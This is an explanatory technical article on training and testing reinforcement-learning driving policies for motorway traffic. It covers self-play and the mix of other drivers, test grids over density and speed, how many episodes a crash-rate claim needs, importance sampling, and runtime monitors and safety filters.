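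The obvious difference between the two is that Gigaflow varied its drivers through reward conditioning. Distelzweig and colleagues plausibly credit this for Gigaflow's robustness, but they don't test the explanation. They used their own reward-conditioned network mainly as surrounding traffic. They also ran it as the ego vehicle among IDM drivers, but not among all the other kinds, so there is no full set of results to compare with the first table. The two systems also differ in scale, maps and network size.

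Their remedy combines the PPO policy with PDM. At each step, PDM proposes 15 ways to follow the lane at different speeds. If every proposal would lead to a collision, leave the road or make no progress, the PPO policy takes over, and a short simulation picks the best of its eight most likely actions. Among IDM drivers, this lowered collisions in the interactive scenes from 4.0% to 0.5%, but the share of scenes in which the vehicle reached its goal also fell, from 80.2% to 66.7%. In replayed traffic, the collision rate was still 14.6%. PDM's rules prevent many errors, partly by making the vehicle wait.

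### Policies that expect others to give way

Self-play rewards arrangements that work between copies. Suppose a vehicle moves into a lane in front of a car that is 5 m/s faster. If the new arrival speeds up at 2 m/s² and the car behind brakes at 2 m/s², their speeds match after the gap has shrunk by

$$\frac{5^2}{2\times 4}\approx 3.1\ \text{m}.$$

The gap shrinks by 6.3 m if the car behind does nothing, and by 12.5 m if its driver speeds up at 1 m/s² to discourage the manoeuvre. A policy trained only with cooperative copies of itself can learn that a 5 m gap is enough. It then collides with drivers who respond in either of these ways, even when the traffic density and initial speeds are the same as in training.

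The Tartu policies show how such an arrangement can contradict the rules of the road. Sisask and colleagues built 63 scenes in which a vehicle on a main road and one behind a stop line on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. The policy drove both vehicles without any collisions, but in 59% of the scenes the vehicle on the main road gave way, where a human driver would normally expect to go first. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one scene, so the way the copies had learned to take turns had almost nothing to do with the markings.

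In CARLA, the policies sometimes pulled out to pass a stopped vehicle while another vehicle approached. Both braked in time, but then neither moved again, because CARLA's scripted driver doesn't make room and the policy couldn't resolve the stand-off. Vehicles got blocked in 17% of scenarios, either in these stand-offs or because they stopped in tight turns. In Waymax, Sisask and colleagues examined 56 failures. In 14% of them the policy hit a vehicle that braked in front of it or came from the side, and in 11% it entered another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it.

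Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on the cooperation of other vehicles. They did not compare the same scenes with copies of the policy and with other drivers, so the size of the effect is unknown, and many failures had other causes, such as driving too close to the edge of the road. The result still qualifies the case for reward conditioning, because these policies used it too. The policies trained for 57 and 630 years of driving, had about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's network, and collided five to ten times as often in Waymax. A policy may need far more training than this to learn to handle all the kinds of drivers that varied rewards produce.

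### Adding other drivers to self-play

Wu and colleagues therefore supplement the policy-controlled traffic in TerraZero with vehicles and obstacles that the policy can't develop shared conventions with. Some vehicles follow the IDM in default, assertive or cautious versions, and some of these switch style mid-episode. A planner similar to PDM controls others. There are also parked cars, crashed vehicles, roadworks and jaywalking pedestrians.

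Even a small share of such drivers gives a lot of practice, but the effect depends on density, as it does with hostile drivers. If 10% of vehicles follow other rules, the chance that at least one neighbour does is 34% with four neighbours and 88% with twenty, the most that a TerraZero vehicle observes. A designer might therefore want a larger share of these drivers in sparse traffic.

TerraZero's policy scored 70.87 on InterPlan, a set of 80 difficult scenes with roadworks, accidents, jaywalkers and lane changes in light to heavy traffic. The simple self-play policy from Distelzweig and colleagues scored 42.1. But InterPlan's vehicles follow versions of the IDM, including conservative and assertive ones, and TerraZero's training contains very similar drivers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the scenes resemble what the policy has practised. The score is good evidence that adding a kind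 of driver to training prepares a policy for that kind, but weak evidence about how the policy handles kinds missing from training.

*SHRED* makes a more controlled comparison between two policies trained on the same maps, with the same vehicle dynamics and rewards. The first trained among pedestrians and cyclists that were also learning, and the second trained with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists. The first scored 67.50 on the 80 InterPlan scenes and the second 54.19, but the difference was only 3.5 points on a larger set of 335 scenes. *SHRED* attributes the gain to learning alongside different kinds of road user, but part of it could come simply from encountering cyclists in training, which the second policy never did.

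TerraZero's policy also trained with scripted pedestrians and scored higher than both, so learned pedestrians are not the only way to get a high score. TerraZero's network and its mixture of other vehicles and obstacles differ from those in *SHRED*. Neither study tested how much the IDM vehicles contribute by removing only them from training.

The maps seem to matter less than the traffic on them. Wu and colleagues trained five policies on different map collections, from five synthetic towns to hundreds of thousands of recorded scenes, and tested each on several cities with replayed traffic. Average safety scores were between 0.722 and 0.740 whatever the training maps. Each result is based on only about 100 scenes, but the similar scores are somewhat encouraging for a designer with few local maps.

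### Behaviour as a separate part of the range

Two episodes can have the same density and speed and still require different actions, so a training range has to include behaviour as well. If $b$ stands for how the other drivers behave, the simulator's full distribution is

$$p(k,v,b)=p(k,v)\,p(b\mid k,v).$$

Limits on density and speed determine only where $p(k,v)$ can be positive. Recordings and self-play leave different parts of the distribution sparsely covered. A recording shows how people drive and how that changes with density, but only at the densities and speeds of the recorded hours, and its drivers can't respond to the policy. Self-play can fill a road to any density with drivers who respond to everything around them, but they all respond as the policy does.

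Ahmad and colleagues' vehicles had stable success rates, but they all used the same policy. The results with replaced drivers also give reason to doubt that those rates would hold among human drivers.

For the example motorway, a designer could use self-play to cover densities from 0 to 100 vehicles per kilometre. IDM drivers with varied settings, as in Lin and colleagues' randomised traffic, could control some of the vehicles, and drivers fitted to recordings could control others, at least at the densities where recordings exist. Each kind of driver should appear across the whole density range, so that the policy also encounters hesitant drivers in a queue. The record of the training range therefore needs a row for the kinds of driver, the share of each, and the densities at which each appeared.

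## Testing the policy and deciding where it may be used

The record of the training range lists the traffic densities, speeds and kinds of driver that the policy practised with, but not how well the policy drives in those conditions. The designer has to test the policy both within and beyond the training range, and then permit its use only in the conditions where it did well enough.

### The test grid

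Before training starts, the designer should write down the test conditions, the number of episodes in each, the definition of success and the result that counts as a pass. A designer who chooses the test traffic after seeing early results can easily end up with traffic that suits the policy.

On the example motorway, training covers densities from 0 to 100 vehicles per kilometre and speed limits from 50 to 110 km/h. The grid below goes past both ends of the speed-limit range and the upper end of the density range. Each cell gives the average speed of steady traffic in km/h, calculated from the road's triangular diagram.

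| Vehicles per km | Limit 40 | Limit 80 | Limit 110 | Limit 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 80 | 110 | 130 |
| 15 | 40 | 80 | 110 | 130 |
| 30 | 40 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| 60 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 120 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The grid has 24 cells but only 13 different kinds of steady traffic, because a speed limit has no effect once congestion keeps everyone below it. The designer can merge cells with the same steady traffic and use the saved episodes to test extra densities near 20, where traffic changes fastest. Merged cells still differ when a queue clears and cars speed up again, so the beginnings and ends of queues need separate tests. The designer should also run the whole grid with each kind of surrounding driver.

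Testing with new random seeds is not enough, because a new seed changes the vehicles' positions but not the density or speed. It mainly shows whether the policy has memorised particular episodes. To test interpolation, the designer can leave densities from 50 to 70 out of training and test at 60. Training without sparse traffic at a low speed limit, then testing on it, shows how the policy handles a new combination of familiar values. The designer can later train a final policy on all these conditions, but the held-out results are then evidence about the training method and only indirectly about that policy.

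Testing on held-out simulator conditions also can't replace testing on data from real roads. In *MetaDrive*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) trained policies on increasing numbers of synthetic maps. Training on more maps improved performance on unseen synthetic maps, but not on scenes recorded by Waymo's cars.

A simple rule-based driver, such as the Intelligent Driver Model with a lane-change rule, should also drive in every cell, to show whether failures come from the traffic or from the policy. In *VLM-SAFE* (2025), for example, the success rate of the paper's own method fell from 0.20 to 0.19 and then 0.15 as four-lane traffic became denser. The success rate of FOSP, the method it was compared with, fell from 0.10 to 0.09 and then 0.08. FOSP lost only two percentage points, but that was a fifth of its initial success rate. Without a rule-based driver in the same traffic, it is hard to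 tell whether both policies were poor or the task was nearly impossible.

The report should give the result for every cell, along with the average and the worst result. The worst result will be somewhat too low by chance. If the true success rate is 95% in all 13 cells and each has 100 test episodes, the lowest measured rate will be about 91% on average. Measuring the worst cell again on fresh episodes corrects this.

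### Averages that reverse a ranking

An average over the grid depends on the weights of the cells:

$$E=\sum_i p_i\,s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the policy's score in cell $i$ and $p_i$ is the cell's share of the total. Huang and colleagues' tests with 0, 20 and 40 vehicles illustrate this. With equal weights, DriveVLM-RL has an average success rate of 0.53 and ChatScene-PPO has 0.50. On a road that is empty 60% of the time, has 20 vehicles 30% of the time and 40 vehicles 10% of the time, ChatScene-PPO leads by 0.68 to 0.62. With 30 trials per density, neither lead is reliable, but the calculation shows that the designer has to fix the weights in advance, preferably from the road's records.

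Testing a policy in a single condition gives that condition all the weight in its score. In *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022) call a task underspecified when its name covers many different environments but researchers evaluate methods on only a few. They studied methods for traffic signal control, which decide when each light turns green. They tested four learning methods and two conventional ones at 164 intersections modelled on Salt Lake City, and weighted each intersection by how often its type occurs there. The score was the average delay per vehicle relative to an untuned fixed schedule, so lower is better and 1 means no improvement.

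The learning method IPPO scored 0.84 at the single intersection used for comparison. Over all 164 intersections, it scored 1.7 and came last. Both conventional methods, a tuned fixed schedule and a rule called max pressure, did better than all four learning methods.

A few very bad results are enough to cause such a reversal. Suppose a learning method scores 0.8 (lower is better) at 80% of intersections, but training goes wrong at the other 20% and it scores 5.3 there. Its average is 1.7. A fixed schedule that scores 0.9 everywhere has a far better average, even though it is worse at four out of five intersections. Jayawardana and colleagues therefore recommend publishing a performance profile, a curve that shows the share of conditions reaching each score. When there are too many conditions to test, they suggest grouping similar ones and testing one from each group. In their study, this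 gave reasonably accurate averages with about half the training runs.

They trained a separate model for every intersection, so their result concerns how reliably a method trains, not how well one policy handles new traffic. They also warn against taking it as evidence that learning is unsuitable for traffic signals. A later benchmark, *IntersectionZoo* (2024), tests generalisation more directly, using eco-driving at intersections modelled on real data. Popular multi-agent learning methods performed poorly on it even in conditions drawn from the training distribution.

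### How many episodes a claim needs

If the true crash rate is $p$ per episode, the chance of $n$ independent episodes without a crash is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A policy with no crashes in 1,000 episodes could have a true crash rate of up to about 0.3%. If it crashes once, the measured rate is 0.1%, but the usual two-sided 95% interval extends to about 0.56%. If the true rate were 0.56%, a test of 1,000 episodes would have one crash or none about 2.5% of the time.

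To claim at most one crash in 10,000 episodes, the designer needs about 30,000 episodes without a crash in each cell. If one crash occurs, the number rises to about 47,000. The policy's true crash rate must also be well below the claimed limit for the policy to have a good chance of passing. A policy with a true rate of one crash in 100,000 episodes has only a 74% chance of completing 30,000 episodes without a crash. The same policy would have a 92% chance of passing a test that runs 47,000 episodes and allows one crash.

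Testing 13 cells takes 390,000 episodes. If each episode lasts a minute, that is 6,500 hours of driving, which 100 processors could simulate in about two hours if each ran 30 times faster than real time. For 95% confidence in all 13 cells at once, each cell needs about 56,000 crash-free episodes rather than 30,000.

A one-minute episode at 110 km/h covers 1.8 km, so one crash in 10,000 episodes is one every 18,000 km, far too many for a car on a public road. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) worked out how much real driving it would take to demonstrate safety. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about their report, gives the death rate used for comparison as 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the same formula, a vehicle would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving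 alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

That calculation leaves out everything known about the vehicle beforehand. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, one contributor says it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to earlier evidence. Suppose a designer is 90% sure that the crash rate is one in 100,000 episodes and gives the remaining 10% to a rate of one in 1,000. After 5,000 episodes without a crash, the probability of the worse rate falls from 10% to under 0.1%. This is far fewer than 30,000 episodes, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the designer's initial 90% estimate.

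### Testing dangerous episodes more often

Measuring a small crash rate takes even more episodes than ruling out a large one. With plain random sampling, the relative standard error is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so measuring a rate of one in 10,000 to within 10% takes about a million episodes. Importance sampling reduces the number by generating dangerous episodes more often and giving each one less weight. If $p(x)$ is the probability of episode $x$ in real traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the test, the estimate is

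$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},\qquad x_i\sim q,$$

where $I$ is 1 if the policy crashes and 0 otherwise.

Suppose another driver cuts in sharply in one episode out of 1,000, and the policy crashes in 10% of those episodes and in no others. Its true crash rate is then one in 10,000 episodes. The designer runs 1,000 episodes and includes a sharp cut-in in half of them. Each episode with a cut-in gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 50 end in a crash, so the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 10,000, which matches the true rate. The standard error is about 14% of the rate. Plain sampling would need over 500,000 episodes for the same precision.

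This works so well because the designer knew which episodes were dangerous. Suppose the policy also crashes in one ordinary episode out of 10,000, which doubles its true crash rate. About 95% of the time, the 500 ordinary episodes in the test would contain no crash, and the estimate would be half the true value. If one of them did end in a crash, its weight of 2 would raise the estimate about twentyfold. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) also warns that importance sampling may not converge on an accurate value when there are few tests. The test distribution must also include everything that could cause a crash, because weighting cannot correct for episodes that never occur in the test.

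Gains are smaller in practice. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) used an algorithm to search for dangerous episodes in a motorway scenario. This search was 2 to 20 times faster than plain sampling.

The weights also depend on $p(x)$, the model of real traffic. If sharp cut-ins really occur in three episodes out of 1,000, the estimated crash rate is three times too low, however many episodes the designer runs. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) found this kind of error in simulated traffic, which had significantly fewer crashes than real traffic when drivers' random variation followed a bell curve. A distribution with more extreme behaviour produced crash rates consistent with the real ones.

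*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) adds human errors to the simulated drivers in the traffic model and tunes how often each error occurs until the model's crashes match real statistics. The method assumes that the crashes an error causes rise in proportion to its frequency. This is true only for small changes, so the method repeats the adjustment in steps. Matching today's crashes doesn't guarantee that the simulated drivers react realistically to an automated car.

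Simulation can also make a limited amount of real driving more informative. *Sim2Val* (2025) paired real drives with simulations of the same events, then used many additional simulations to correct the real average. With this method, 138 real events were enough to estimate the average closest distance to another vehicle at intersections as precisely as 807 real events alone. The correlation between simulated and real distances was 0.995. However, a simulator that reproduces distances well may not reproduce rare crashes.

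### Faults that make a policy look robust

The test traffic may be easier than the training traffic. In the *MetaDrive* study, policies trained on more than 100 recorded scenes did slightly better in the test scenes than in training. Li, Peng and colleagues suggest this is because they picked the test scenes carefully by hand, whereas the training scenes came from raw data with some invalid cases. In Zwetsloot's study, most of the test traffic was no denser than the training traffic. Running a rule-based driver in both sets of conditions would reveal such a difference in difficulty.

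If success requires only survival, an overly cautious policy can still score well, so the designer should report arrivals, collisions, departures from the road and average speed separately.

Choosing a policy by its test score inflates that score, as may have happened when the merge study chose among 30 policies. The same happens when a designer chooses among versions saved during a single training run. If 20 versions all have a true success rate of 90% and the designer tests each in 100 episodes, the best will score about 95%. On new episodes, that version should score about 90%.

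Few training seeds are a problem that more test episodes can't solve. If $m$ training runs have true success rates with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and each policy drives $n$ test episodes, the standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{m}+\frac{p(1-p)}{mn}},$$

where $p$ is here the average success rate. With $\sigma$ at 5 percentage points, a success rate of 90%, three training runs and 1,000 episodes each, the standard error is 2.9 points. Running 10,000 episodes each hardly changes it, but ten training runs reduce it to 1.6. This matters when the designer wants to know whether one training range is better than another. To approve one particular network for the road, the designer needs many test episodes with that network, and the other training runs are less relevant.

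### From test results to permitted conditions

A policy can fail inside its operational design domain, the conditions it is meant to work in. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes parts of the domain missing from the training data from parts that the data cover but the model learned badly. Testing across the grid can reveal both, and the designer then permits the policy only in the cells where it passed. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) takes a similar approach for an object detector. It derives a readable description of the permitted conditions from the data on which the detector worked reliably, and adds a monitor that checks whether those conditions hold during driving.

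Suppose the policy on the example motorway passes at every density up to 60 vehicles per kilometre with limits of 80 and 110 km/h. It fails with a limit of 130 km/h, and at 90 vehicles per kilometre with any limit. The car can avoid 130 km/h by driving more slowly, but dense traffic is harder to avoid because a queue may form when the car is already on the motorway. The operator could run the car only at hours when the records show no queues, or have a human driver take over when traffic slows. The designer could also test whether the policy passes at 90 vehicles per kilometre with a lower top speed and a longer minimum gap. Without tests at 70 and 80, the permitted range ends at 60 vehicles per kilometre.

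### Monitoring speed and density

The car can measure its own speed directly, but a single count of nearby cars is a poor measure of density, especially when some cars hide others from the sensor. In congestion, the speed of the surrounding cars is a better measure, because it falls from 10 km/h at 90 vehicles per kilometre to 7 km/h at 100. In free flow, density can hardly be estimated from speed, so the car has to average its counts over time.

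Averaging reduces false alarms but delays real ones. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) and *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) therefore measure a monitor by its worst average delay and its mean time between false alarms. Both track how wrong the car's predictions of other vehicles' movements are. The classic method adds up the evidence for a change:

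$$W_t=\max\left(0,\;W_{t-1}+\log\frac{g(e_t)}{f(e_t)}\right).$$

Here $e_t$ is the latest prediction error, $f$ is its distribution in familiar traffic, and $g$ is its distribution after the change. The monitor raises an alarm when $W_t$ exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the car measures ten independent errors per second, and unfamiliar traffic raises their average by one standard deviation. If the detector is set to allow one false alarm per hour, it takes about 2 seconds to detect the change. If it is set to allow one per 100 hours, it takes about 3 seconds, during which a car at 110 km/h travels 92 m. If the average rises by only 0.3 standard deviations, detection takes over half a minute. Real errors are not independent, so actual delays will be longer.

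A monitor that takes even 3 seconds is too slow when a car is approaching the end of a queue. If the car is travelling at 110 km/h and the queue is moving at 10 km/h, the gap closes at 28 m/s, so a sensor with a range of 100 m detects the queue 3.6 seconds before a collision. The policy itself has to handle this case, unless roadside detectors warn the car earlier. A monitor is better suited to slower changes, such as traffic that gets denser over several minutes.

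### How well monitors detect unfamiliar traffic

In *Forecasting the Past*, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) tested a monitor that detects unfamiliar traffic without needing a definition of it. A network predicts the second half of a vehicle's recent path from the first half. The monitor then calculates how much the network's internal values would have to change to correct the prediction, and treats a large change as a sign of unfamiliar traffic. The calculation takes about 3 milliseconds.

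They report the area under the curve, on which guessing scores 50%. The table also gives a rough estimate of the share of unfamiliar cases a monitor would detect if it gave false alarms in 5% of familiar cases, assuming that the scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

| What the monitor had to detect | Area under the curve | Detected with 5% false alarms (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
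| New cities and weather | 71.0% | 19% |
| Vehicles faster than any in training | 79.2% | 31% |
| Collision one second ahead, roundabout | 95.8% | 79% |
| Collision one second ahead, intersection | 96.1% | 80% |
| Collision one second ahead, merge | 99.9% | over 99% |

The monitor predicted collisions much better than it detected unfamiliar conditions. De Vita and colleagues call the speed result less reliable because it varied between runs and the unfamiliar cases often needed smaller changes than the familiar ones. For the ego vehicle's speed, a simple comparison with the training maximum would work better than any of these scores.

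The collision results come from policies driving in the highway-env simulator, with 1,000 safe episodes and 1,000 that ended in a collision. Collisions are far rarer on real roads. If one episode in 10,000 leads to a collision, a monitor that detects 80% of collisions and raises false alarms in 5% of safe episodes gives about 600 false alarms for every correct one. A one-second warning is also short, because braking at 7 m/s² for a second slows a car by only 25 km/h.

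Unfamiliar traffic also isn't always dangerous, so Lin, Dutta and colleagues monitor danger directly in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025). They trained a race car with one other vehicle on the track and tested it with up to five. Their monitor predicts where all the vehicles will be over the next five steps and raises an alarm if the car might come within 5.4 m of another. The safety margin it adds to the prediction grows after the monitor underestimates the danger and shrinks after it overestimates it.

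| Monitor, with five other vehicles | Dangerous moments detected | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction without a margin | 82% | 71% |
| Adaptive margin | 97% | 54% |
| Adaptive margin and retraining | 98% | 59% |

The complete system missed very little, but about four alarms in ten were false. It had also retrained its prediction network on paths from the new traffic, which a car meeting that traffic for the first time couldn't do. Lin, Dutta and colleagues assume the monitor knows every vehicle's exact position, so errors would be more common with real sensors. The adaptive margin's mathematical guarantee covers only the long-run average, so a monitor could satisfy it and still make most of its errors at the most dangerous moments.

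### Slowing down, handing over or stopping

After an alarm, the car can slow down, ask a human to take over or stop, which is the last resort on a motorway. Slowing down is usually the best first response because it does little harm if the alarm is false, though a car that drives much more slowly than the surrounding traffic becomes an obstacle. If a driver needs ten seconds to take control, a car at 110 km/h travels 306 m in that time, and the policy has to drive that distance without evidence that it can handle the traffic.

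The response also needs testing. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) points out that an earlier system, AESOP, plans a path to a fixed fallback destination without checking whether the path is safe. The designer should therefore deliberately trigger each response in every cell of the grid, including those outside the permitted range.

A safety filter can also intervene at individual actions without taking over the whole drive. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, gives each episode a budget of risk. At each step, the filter permits a risk of at most

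$$\tau_t=\frac{\text{remaining budget}}{\text{remaining steps}}\times g(d_t,\Delta_t),$$

where $d_t$ is the local density, $\Delta_t$ measures how much it has just changed, and $g$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that is lower in dense or changing traffic. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.1. If the car uses half the budget in the first 20 steps, the limit falls to 0.0625, and a factor of 0.5 in dense traffic halves it again. When the policy proposes a riskier action, the filter replaces it with a safer one.

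With the filter, the average collision rate over four highway-env driving tasks with varying traffic fell from 8.2% to 0.7%, which is still about 70 times the target of one crash in 10,000. Tomashevskiy compares the filter only with no filter, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the density factor. The collision rate also doesn't measure how much progress the cars made. The guarantee that every action stays within the limit assumes that a sufficiently safe action always exists, and there may be none in a fast line of cars with short gaps.

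Frequent interventions can also leave the learned policy in control for little of the time. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) measured this effect in electricity networks. When the monitor was set to miss at most 10% of critical states, a conventional controller took over in 75.8% of test episodes and removed 94% of the extra cost from broken operating limits. When the setting was 20%, the controller took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88% of the extra cost. The figures would differ for driving, but a designer can plot the same trade-off from simulated drives before choosing a setting.

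For every alarm, the car should record the speed, the estimated density and the outcome. If most alarms come from harmless traffic at 65 vehicles per kilometre, just above the permitted 60, the designer can test the policy at 70 with new episodes and raise the limit if it passes.
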